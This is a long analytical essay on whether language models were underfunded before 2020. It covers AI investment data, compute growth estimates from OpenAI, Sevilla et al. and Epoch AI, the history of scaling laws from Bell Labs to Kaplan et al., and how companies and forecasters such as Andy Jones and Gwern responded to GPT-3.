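This record could mean that AI was overfunded and that investors chose the wrong targets. The AI Index found that the number of newly funded AI companies fell every year after 2017, while private investment rose from $23.0 billion in 2017 to $38.7 billion in 2019. Investors may have run out of good ideas to back, or the surviving companies may have matured and needed more capital. The investment data do not record returns, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Judgments also change over time, even for self-driving, which looked like a costly mistake in 2020 and looks less like one now that Waymo has paying passengers.

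The claim that money went to the wrong targets also depends on whether investors could have moved it. Ford and GM paid for self-driving research because driverless cars threatened their own business, and they had no comparable reason to fund language models. Venture funds had more freedom, but they mostly choose among companies that seek funding, and before 2020 few founders sought it to train a general language model.

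The other reading is that investors sensibly preferred products whose customers they could already identify. Taxi passengers already paid for rides, banks already paid to prevent fraud, and Toutiao already had readers. Investors could estimate the size of those markets before the technology was ready, but they could not do so for a model whose uses would become clear only after it was trained. This reading explains the overall pattern better than the first, without assuming that investors were foolish.

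Investors' preference for visible customers can explain why language models got a small share of the money, but not why they got almost none. Self-driving had a visible market but was still a risky investment. Its backers accepted years without revenue, a technology that did not yet work, and single deals of a billion dollars or more. People willing to take those risks were not too cautious to spend $5 million on a training run. Investors must also have doubted that a much larger model would be worth having, or never considered the possibility.

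## How fast training compute was already growing before 2020

Developers trained increasingly large AI systems of other kinds despite doubts about larger language models. Through the 2010s, the compute used in the largest training runs grew far faster than computer hardware improved. This is the strongest evidence against underinvestment, because a field that increases the compute in its largest experiments tenfold in a year does not appear to be neglecting scale.

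### Competing doubling times

The best-known measurement is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018. They estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. When a paper fully described the network, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they worked from chip-hours, assuming GPU utilisation of about a third.

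The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularised deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in 2012. Its developers trained it on two GPUs for five to six days, which works out to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. For the whole sample, OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compute therefore doubled 18 times in 61 months, or once every 3.4 months. OpenAI found the same doubling time for its whole sample. At that pace, compute grows more than tenfold a year. In 2019 OpenAI added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

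OpenAI attributed most of the growth after 2012 to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most large-scale results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, and larger runs had limited value because splitting the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. Much larger batches of examples, automated searches for better network designs, and chips such as TPUs then raised the limit on useful run size. So for part of the decade, a bigger budget for a single run would have brought little benefit.

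Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute grew slowly before 2010 and much faster afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large corporate models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Compute grew more slowly within this group.

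When they fitted a single line to the years OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate was sound for its period. They argue that OpenAI's sample mixed ordinary models with the first few very large ones, and that the jump between the two groups made the line steeper. However, they picked out the very large models by eye and set the statistical threshold afterwards, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

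Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* avoids that choice by tracking the ten models that had used the most compute at each date, up to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database updated in September 2025, covers a much broader set of models. The table gives each result as a doubling time and a yearly multiple.

| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
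|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 12 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All models, 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at each date, 2010 to June 2020 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
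| Epoch AI | Ten largest at each date, 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–2025 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |

Comparing two models gives a rough check on the growth rate without fitting a line. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculate that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is about 19 doublings in the 92 months from September 2012 to May 2020, or one every five months. They also write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. This cannot be right, because it would have produced 27 doublings over those 92 months, a rise of about 140 million times.

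Growth also slowed abruptly after October 2017, which the five-month average doesn't show. About 18 of the 19 doublings had happened by then, and the last one took until GPT-3.

### Growth and level

Fast growth in training compute doesn't rule out underinvestment, because spending can grow quickly and still be too low. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs in less than a week. Suppose a run 1,000 times as large would have been worth paying for in 2012. Even if the worthwhile size had stayed the same, a field growing tenfold a year would have needed three years to reach it.

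Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the compute available. On this account, developers then learned that larger networks worked better and scaled up their runs quickly, until runs above about 10^22 FLOP (some 116 petaflop/s-days) required large dedicated clusters and better chips. If so, the fast growth is a sign that earlier runs had been too small. But compute would have grown in much the same way if developers had raised their spending promptly each time a new technique made more chips useful, as OpenAI's history of the period implies. The growth rate alone cannot show which account is right, and Epoch AI says it is not confident in its own.

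AlphaGo Zero used an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017 and GPT-3 used 3,640, so the record for training compute only doubled in 31 months. This comparison depends on the AlphaGo Zero figure, and estimates of it vary. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) puts GPT-3 at only 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero, according to Sevilla and colleagues' summary. *On AI and Compute*, a blog post from March 2019, uses a round figure of 1,000 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's running list of large models gives a far smaller figure, but its own cost estimate makes that figure doubtful.

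| Source of the AlphaGo Zero figure | Petaflop/s-days | GPT-3 as a multiple | Implied doubling time, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov | About 2,400 | 1.5 | 53 months |
| Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, from OpenAI's data | 1,860 | 2.0 | 32 months |
| *On AI and Compute* | About 1,000 | 3.6 | 17 months |
| Epoch AI's running list | 7.5 | About 480 | 3.5 months |

The three larger figures all derive from OpenAI's work, so their agreement is weak support. Only the smallest could change the conclusion, since it would imply that rapid growth continued without a pause until GPT-3. But if that doubtful figure were right, AlphaGo Zero would not have held the record, and growth would have to be measured from Google's neural translation system of 2016. That system used about 79 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's rough estimate, and GPT-3 used 46 times as much 44 months later. This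 is a doubling every eight months, still much slower than before.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data, so DeepMind could not simply have trained a language model with the same programme. This leaves open whether its engineers could have used those chips for language.

General language models were much further behind the largest AI models. In June 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design GPT-3 later used, with a training run of 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Four months later, AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much. From the first Transformer to GPT-3, training compute grew about 41,000-fold in 35 months, doubling every 2.3 months. In Epoch AI's broader sample of notable language models, it grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year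 around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of any kind.

These figures fit much better with the claim that general language models were underfunded than with the claim that AI as a whole was. But Google spent heavily on compute for its translation system in 2016, when it had a product that needed it, so the shortage affected models without an obvious use more than language research in general.

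### How quickly a careful investor would scale up

Even an investor who suspects that a very large model would work has good reason to build up to it in steps. When returns are uncertain, developers usually invest, deploy a product to see what it earns, and then decide whether to spend more, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

Suppose a developer is considering a training run that would use 1,000 units of compute. It could first try runs of 10 and 100 units, each with an even chance of showing that the next run is not worth doing. Starting small uses 10 units, then another 100 half the time and another 1,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of 310. If both tests succeed, the developer has used 1,110 units instead of 1,000 and lost some time. Starting small is therefore worthwhile unless the delay is very expensive or the small runs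 reveal little about the large one.

If a developer takes a year to train a model, study it and win approval for the next budget, and each model uses ten times as much compute as the last, compute doubles every 3.6 months. The trend OpenAI found for 2012 to 2017 was slightly faster, so by this standard the field as a whole was not slow. By contrast, a developer that never raises its budget gains compute only as hardware gets cheaper. Carey estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which gives 1.2 to 1.8 times as much compute each year for the same money. Growth in that range is slow because it involves no increase in spending.

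The record for training compute grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which is within the slow range. But Sevilla and colleagues caution that outliers dominate trends in records. Without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, the compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, nearly the same as the 7.2 months they found for 2009 to 2016. Spending on the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues. That is a cautious pace, but it still multiplies spending by ten about every two and a half years.

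The argument for scaling up in steps is weaker when the next step is cheap. At the highest published price for training GPT-2, a run 100 times as expensive would have cost about $4.3 million. A start-up had reason to reach that scale in two stages. Google would have saved too little from an intermediate test to justify much delay, so its pace in language models is harder to explain by prudence alone.

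### Predictions that growth would stop

A funder in 2018 could also have read a forecast that this growth would soon end. Carey used OpenAI's original estimate that compute doubled every 3.5 months to calculate that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments, and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the American government $200 billion. On these assumptions, companies would reach their limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Very large improvements in specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

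OpenAI's Greg Brockman disagreed, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. Garfinkel interpreted the same data more pessimistically in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in February 2019. As *On AI and Compute* summarises his argument, if recent progress had needed such huge increases in compute, each increase had achieved less than people thought, and progress would suffer when the increases stopped. *On AI and Compute* estimated that the trend could last at most about two and a half more years.

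By 2021 Lyzhov had argued that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published its analysis, because the largest runs had since grown by less than one doubling. In January 2022 Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-3 fell well short of their trend line, which implied a run of about 20,000 petaflop/s-days by then. They calculated that staying on the line would cost more than US GDP by 2026, and concluded that the trend would break within two to three years if it had not already. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and thought that future progress would depend far more on efficient methods than on massive increases in compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that growth had slowed and that demand for the largest models seemed limited.

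They were right about the 3.4-month trend, but compute kept growing rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 65 times as much as GPT-3, and that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. That is a doubling roughly every six months since GPT-3. Spending never reached the limits in Carey's calculation, as Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million was one fortieth of what he thought a company could afford.

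Forecasters now expect the slowdown later. *Slowdown After 2028* puts it towards the end of the decade, after computing systems for frontier training have grown by a factor of about 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that leading developers can keep increasing their share of the world's AI chips for a few more years, and that further scaling would then require transforming the economy.

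Epoch AI also tested whether the growth after 2020 was unusual. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, and GPT-4 falls within that range. The upper end of the range is about nine times the lower end, so this is a weak test. But it gives no sign that developers had been holding back on compute and suddenly stopped doing so after 2020. They kept increasing it at about the pace of the 2010s, and by then much more of it was going to language models.

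## What scaling experiments had shown by 2020

Spending more on compute makes sense only if larger runs give better results, and researchers had been measuring the size of the improvement since the early 1990s. They summarised their measurements in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. Most are power laws, in which multiplying an input by ten always multiplies the error by the same fraction, set by the exponent. With an exponent of 1, ten times the data cuts the error to a tenth. With 0.5 the error falls to about a third, and with 0.05 only to 89% of its original value.

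### Early learning curves

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, faced a small version of the funder's problem at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They had a new network for reading handwritten digits, and training it on all 60,000 examples would take three weeks. Choosing between networks on a small sample was risky, because the one that did best with 10,000 examples might fall behind with 15,000. They therefore trained each network on several medium-sized samples and fitted a curve:

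test error = *a* + *b* / *l*^*α*

Here *l* is the number of training examples, *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *b* and *α* set the height and steepness of the curve. The error on the training examples rises towards *a*, roughly as *a* − *b* / *l*^*α*. Adding the two errors gives 2*a* and subtracting them gives 2*b* / *l*^*α*, so a few small runs are enough to estimate *a*, *b* and *α*.

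They forecast from runs on up to 12,000 digits that the new network, trained on the full set, would make fewer than half as many errors as the old one. They then spent the three weeks training it, and the result agreed well with the forecast. This was reason to expect that a network of fixed size would improve predictably over a fivefold increase in data, but it didn't show what would happen if the network were enlarged as well. The exponents were between 0.5 and 1, which is steep by later standards, and were smaller for harder tasks.

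Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that researchers still trained most language programs on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were available online. They chose a task in which a program picks the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". As with next-token prediction, ordinary text supplied the right answers without hand labeling. They trained four simple learning methods on between 100,000 and 1 billion words. Errors fell as the amount of text grew, in a pattern that researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, later interpreted as a power law. The study gave reason to expect that more text would keep improving performance on a narrow language task, but it did not involve large neural networks or programs that write.

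### 300 million images

By 2017, image networks had been getting larger and the chips that trained them more powerful for five years, but the largest data set in common use still had about 1 million images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of using far more. They trained the same 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from an internal Google collection, then adapted it to tasks such as finding objects in photographs. An algorithm had labelled the images, and about a fifth of its labels were wrong.

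Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points. On a standard object-detection test, training on 300 million images instead of 1 million raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. Sun and colleagues concluded that exponential increases in data would still bring "modest performance improvements".

Sun and colleagues also gave reasons to think they had underestimated the effect. Training took two months on 50 GPUs, and they stopped after four of the ten planned passes through the data. A 152-layer network gained 3 points from the extra images, while a 50-layer one gained only 1.87. An earlier experiment with 100 million photographs had shown no further gains in object detection, which they attributed mainly to its networks being too small. A funder could conclude that a plateau may come from the network rather than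 the data. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern in 2018 with images from Instagram.

### Baidu's test across four fields

The widest study of the decade came out in December 2017. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to test machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field they took leading networks, divided the training data into portions that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best network size for each portion. For a network of fixed size, they fitted this formula:

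error = *α* *m*^*β* + *γ*

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *β* is a negative exponent, and *γ* is the level at which the error stops falling. Their full learning curve has three regions. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories, networks stayed in this region until they had about 25 images per category. In the power-law region, each additional example reduces the error, which falls in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Finally, the curve flattens near an irreducible error, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no certain answer. Hestness and colleagues reached this last region only on toy problems.

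Error also stops falling early when the network is too small. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving up to about 860 hours. Matching the network's size to the amount of data makes the error follow the power law for longer, and the exponents below describe that best case.

Researchers score language models by their loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, which are shown without their minus signs.

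| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Cut from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, by word | Loss | 0.066–0.070 | 14–15% | 20,000–36,000 times |
| Language model, by character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | 49–50% | 10 times |
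| Image classification | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

Readers of these results had good reason to expect that more data and larger networks would improve performance in any of the four areas. But a manager using the table to allocate a budget would probably have put language models last. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. The comparison between areas is rough, since a percentage cut in loss is not worth the same as an equal percentage cut in wrong characters.

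Better designs and training methods lowered the whole curve but did not change its steepness. Two quite different kinds of word model had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended scaling as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they thought often depends on "unreliable epiphany".

The paper gave no exponent for compute, but readers could have derived one from its results. The best size for a word model grew as the 0.69 power of the data. With a fixed number of passes through the data, compute grows as data times model size, or as the 1.69 power of the data. Ten times the data therefore requires about 49 times the compute and cuts the loss by 14%, so loss falls as the 0.039 power of compute. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 9%. Two years later, OpenAI measured this cut directly and found 11%.

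### Predicting large runs from small ones

Baidu's method was expensive because it involved searching for the best network at every scale, including the largest. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tried to avoid this with a single formula for data and network size:

error = *a* / *n*^*α* + *b* / *m*^*β* + *c*

In this formula, *n* is the amount of data, *m* is the number of parameters and *c* is the floor. The full version includes a correction for networks so small that they only guess. If a developer enlarges the network without adding data, the data term does not shrink, and the extra parameters soon bring almost no improvement. The formula therefore gives the most useful network size for a given amount of data.

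The researchers tested their formula on six image collections and three text collections. In one test, they fitted it to networks with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the full data, then forecast the results for all the larger combinations of network and data size. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.5% for ImageNet and 0.5% for a text collection of 100 million words.

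For a funder, this was the best published evidence that cheap experiments could predict the result of an expensive one. But the largest language model Rosenfeld and colleagues trained had 41 million parameters, while GPT-2, released earlier that year, had 1.5 billion. They also kept every training setting constant and left it to later work to show that the formula holds when developers adjust those settings.

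### OpenAI's laws for language models

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the first of these studies to focus on Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. They trained models of many sizes on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and found three power laws relating prediction error to model size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Each law applies when the other two inputs are not limiting performance.

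| Input | Predicted loss | Range tested | Cut in loss from doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 5% |
| Data in tokens, *D* | (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | 6% |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days, *C* | (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 3% |

The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues also measured a compute exponent of 0.057 in runs that all processed the same number of tokens between parameter updates. They recommended 0.050 for predictions because it assumes that the developer chooses the number of tokens per update well.

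The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that, for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer should make the model about five times as large and process about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

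OpenAI's and Baidu's results differed on how much more data a larger model needs. Baidu's exponent for word models implied that a network with ten times the parameters is the best choice only when there is about 28 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI calculated that 5.5 times as much data was enough to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training text that do not help with new text. A funder relying on Baidu's result might have worried about running out of text, while one relying on OpenAI's would have worried mainly about chips. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study concluded that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate.

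### Reliable or disappointing

With an exponent of 0.05, increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Increasing compute a hundredfold multiplies the loss by 0.794, a cut of about 21%. The total is slightly less than 22% because the second 11% cut applies to a loss that has already fallen.

The next table converts these percentages into dollars, using OpenAI's formula and the rate of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day that Andy Jones used in 2020. The last column gives the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token, calculated as *e* to the power of minus the loss.

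| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Approximate cost | Predicted loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | $100,000 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | $10 million | 1.68 | 19% |

To an optimistic budget holder, this was an unusually safe research project, because it was possible to predict how much a given sum would achieve, which is true of few research projects. The points lay on a straight line across a huge range, and Baidu had found similar exponents with other networks and other text. OpenAI's models also improved at nearly the same rate on books and Wikipedia, which were not in their training data.

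A sceptic could object that each 11% improvement cost ten times as much as the one before. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million would increase the typical probability of the correct token from 15% to 19%, and the formula gave no reason to think anyone would pay for that. The extra $9 million might instead have halved the errors of a speech recogniser that already had customers.

The percentages may also understate the gain, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest possible loss is 1.5. Going from 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s-days then cuts the avoidable part of the loss from 0.61 to 0.38, or by 38%, although the total falls by only 11%. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point by imagining random characters added to every text, which would raise the loss without making the model any worse. But nobody knew what the lowest possible loss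 was. Their rough guess was about 1.7, and if that was right, a $10 million run would already have reached it.

That guess came from a contradiction between two of their laws. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must fail by then. They described that point as "many orders of magnitude away" and said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a third of the estimated compute. A cautious funder could reasonably have feared that the curve would flatten within the next few models.

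The size of the extrapolation was another reason for caution. Bell Labs had checked a forecast over a fivefold increase in data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues over a sixteenfold increase in parameters. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory to explain their laws, so it was hard to know when to trust the laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such laws as local fits, since the slope can differ from one range to another.

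### Loss and usefulness

In speech recognition, a scaling law predicted how many characters a system would get wrong, which is close to what customers cared about when dictating a message. Banko and Brill measured correct words, and Sun and colleagues measured how well a network found objects. A language model's loss is less closely tied to what customers want, because it measures how well the model predicts the next token, averaged over all kinds of text. A scaling law for loss does not show whether the model can translate a letter, answer a question or write a working program, or how much compute it would need to do so.

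Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether further improvement in loss would make models better at useful language tasks. They also suggested that a smooth loss curve might not reveal sudden changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. That could be a reason to hope for more than 11%, but it was not a forecast. A funder could predict the loss of a model like GPT-3 fairly well, but had no published method for predicting its abilities.

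### Who found them first, and who could have read them

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu claimed the first measurements of scaling across a broad range of fields and models. Rosenfeld and colleagues claimed the first formula that combined data and network size and gave accurate forecasts from small runs. Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to theirs, and added a law for compute and a rule for dividing a fixed amount of it.

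The basic idea was much older. Theorists had derived power-law learning curves for simple networks by 1992, and Bell Labs used one to make a real decision a year later. Neither Baidu nor Rosenfeld and colleagues cited the Bell Labs paper, so the field seems to have partly forgotten its own result. Baidu's own 2016 paper on its speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, had also reported power-law gains from more data. The paper's lead author, Dario Amodei, later guided the work of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI.

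The results available to a funder depended on the date and on the funder's employer. The Bell Labs, Banko and Brill, Google and Baidu results were all public by the end of 2017, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' by September 2019. OpenAI's scaling laws became public in January 2020, and GPT-3 followed in May. OpenAI had to fund and train GPT-3 before May, so outsiders had little time to act on the same evidence.

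OpenAI's managers had more evidence than outside funders. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had finished their work when a similar 2019 paper appeared, apparently Rosenfeld and colleagues'. If that was the paper, OpenAI may have known its compute exponent by the autumn of 2019. An outside funder setting a budget in 2018 had only Baidu's exponents, and would have had to calculate the return on compute from them.

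## How companies responded to scaling results, 2017 to 2022

By the end of 2017, Baidu had published evidence that language models improve predictably with more data and larger networks. The release dates of later models give a rough measure of how quickly companies acted on such results.

| Published | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
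|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million | About 1 | 0.0003 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | About 20 | 0.005 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | About 100 | 0.03 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | About 400 | 0.1 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | About 180 | 0.05 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3,640 | 1 |
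| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | About 850, for a version with 82 billion parameters | 0.2 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | About 3,700 | 1 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | About 10,000 | 3 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | About 6,000 | 1.6 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | About 29,000 | 8 |

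Most of the compute figures from Turing-NLG onwards are rough estimates that multiply parameters by training tokens by six, since training a Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP and agrees with OpenAI's figure. PaLM trained on 780 billion, which gives 2.5 × 10^24. The figures for the four oldest models are rougher and could be off by a factor of two or more. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperCLOVA with 204 billion parameters, but its paper described a smaller version.

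Within a year of GPT-2, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each trained a language model five to eleven times its size. A comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?* noted that Google had needed only half a year to produce T5.

The response to GPT-3 was slower. Gwern, the pseudonymous American who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, looked for comparable models on 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper. He found none near its size, and none that had even passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. He counted only dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Google already had a translation model with 600 billion parameters, but it was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network and so needs far less compute than a dense model of the same size.

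Naver's announcement came a year after GPT-3. PaLM followed GPT-3 by 23 months and used about eight times as much compute. The first model publicly known to have used more than ten times GPT-3's compute was GPT-4, released in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's earlier trend, a tenfold increase would have taken about 11 months.

Release dates overstate how long companies took to respond. DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021 but trained it in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind must have decided to build a model of GPT-3's size very soon after that paper appeared, if not before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

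### Jones's forecast

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". By his figures, a billion-dollar training run would have cost about 5% of the $20 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent on R&D in a year. He thought executives only needed to stop treating language processing as blue-sky research and start counting the quarters until it made a profit.

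Gwern read the same paper but thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". His prediction was closer to what happened over the next year.

Nine months after the post, a reader remarked that nobody had publicised a project with anything like 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called his post "shrill" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He thought he had wrongly treated his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew of nobody else who had, even among people he would have expected to do the same. He still believed in the overhang, in the sense that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who held those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this.

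He also made a smaller prediction, that there was a substantial chance of someone revealing a model ten times larger within 18 months. If the 18 months began in July 2020, they ended in January 2022, when Megatron-Turing NLG led with about three times GPT-3's compute. If they began with his reply, he was nearly right, because by October 2022 PaLM had used eight times GPT-3's compute and GPT-4 had been trained but was still secret. Spending on the scale he had first imagined took more than four years to arrive. In late 2024 Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that most leading developers were operating at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three.

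Jones had claimed that companies could afford a hundredfold increase and that GPT-3 would convince them to pay for it. He retracted only the second claim. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because by his own figures a hundredfold run needed chips worth three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Still, nobody had announced even a tenfold run by April 2021, and chip supply does not explain that well. Either several rich companies misjudged the same opportunity, or it looked less certain to them than it did to Jones.

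### Disbelief at Google Brain and DeepMind

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that Google's laboratories had the money, chips and people but did not believe that scale alone would produce general abilities. He thought Google Brain, the company's in-house research group, was too practical to spend heavily on speculative research, and built very large models mainly where it expected to use them, as in Google Translate. DeepMind, which Google also owned, in his account expected general AI to require the right algorithms, and was trying to find them by replicating the brain more or less module by module. It would spend heavily on enlarging a method that had already solved a hard problem, such as AlphaZero for board games or AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II, but saw much less reason to enlarge a simple text predictor and wait for abilities to appear.

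OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it was unlikely to beat DeepMind using the same methods and had little to lose by trying a different approach. To fund the attempt, it added a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment.

Amodei's recollections support part of this. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that when he entered the field in late 2014, everyone was saying the necessary algorithms did not exist yet. People later objected that models could learn syntax but not meaning, or could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. At first he assumed the experts were right and he was wrong.

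But some people at Google believed in scaling. Andrew Ng, who started Google Brain, recalls in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* that he made scaling up deep learning the group's first goal, because small experiments at Stanford had persuaded him that larger models of every kind did better. T5 also used more compute than any other language model when Google published it. If Google Brain lacked confidence in scaling by 2020, it had either lost its earlier confidence or believed in scaling only where a product would benefit.

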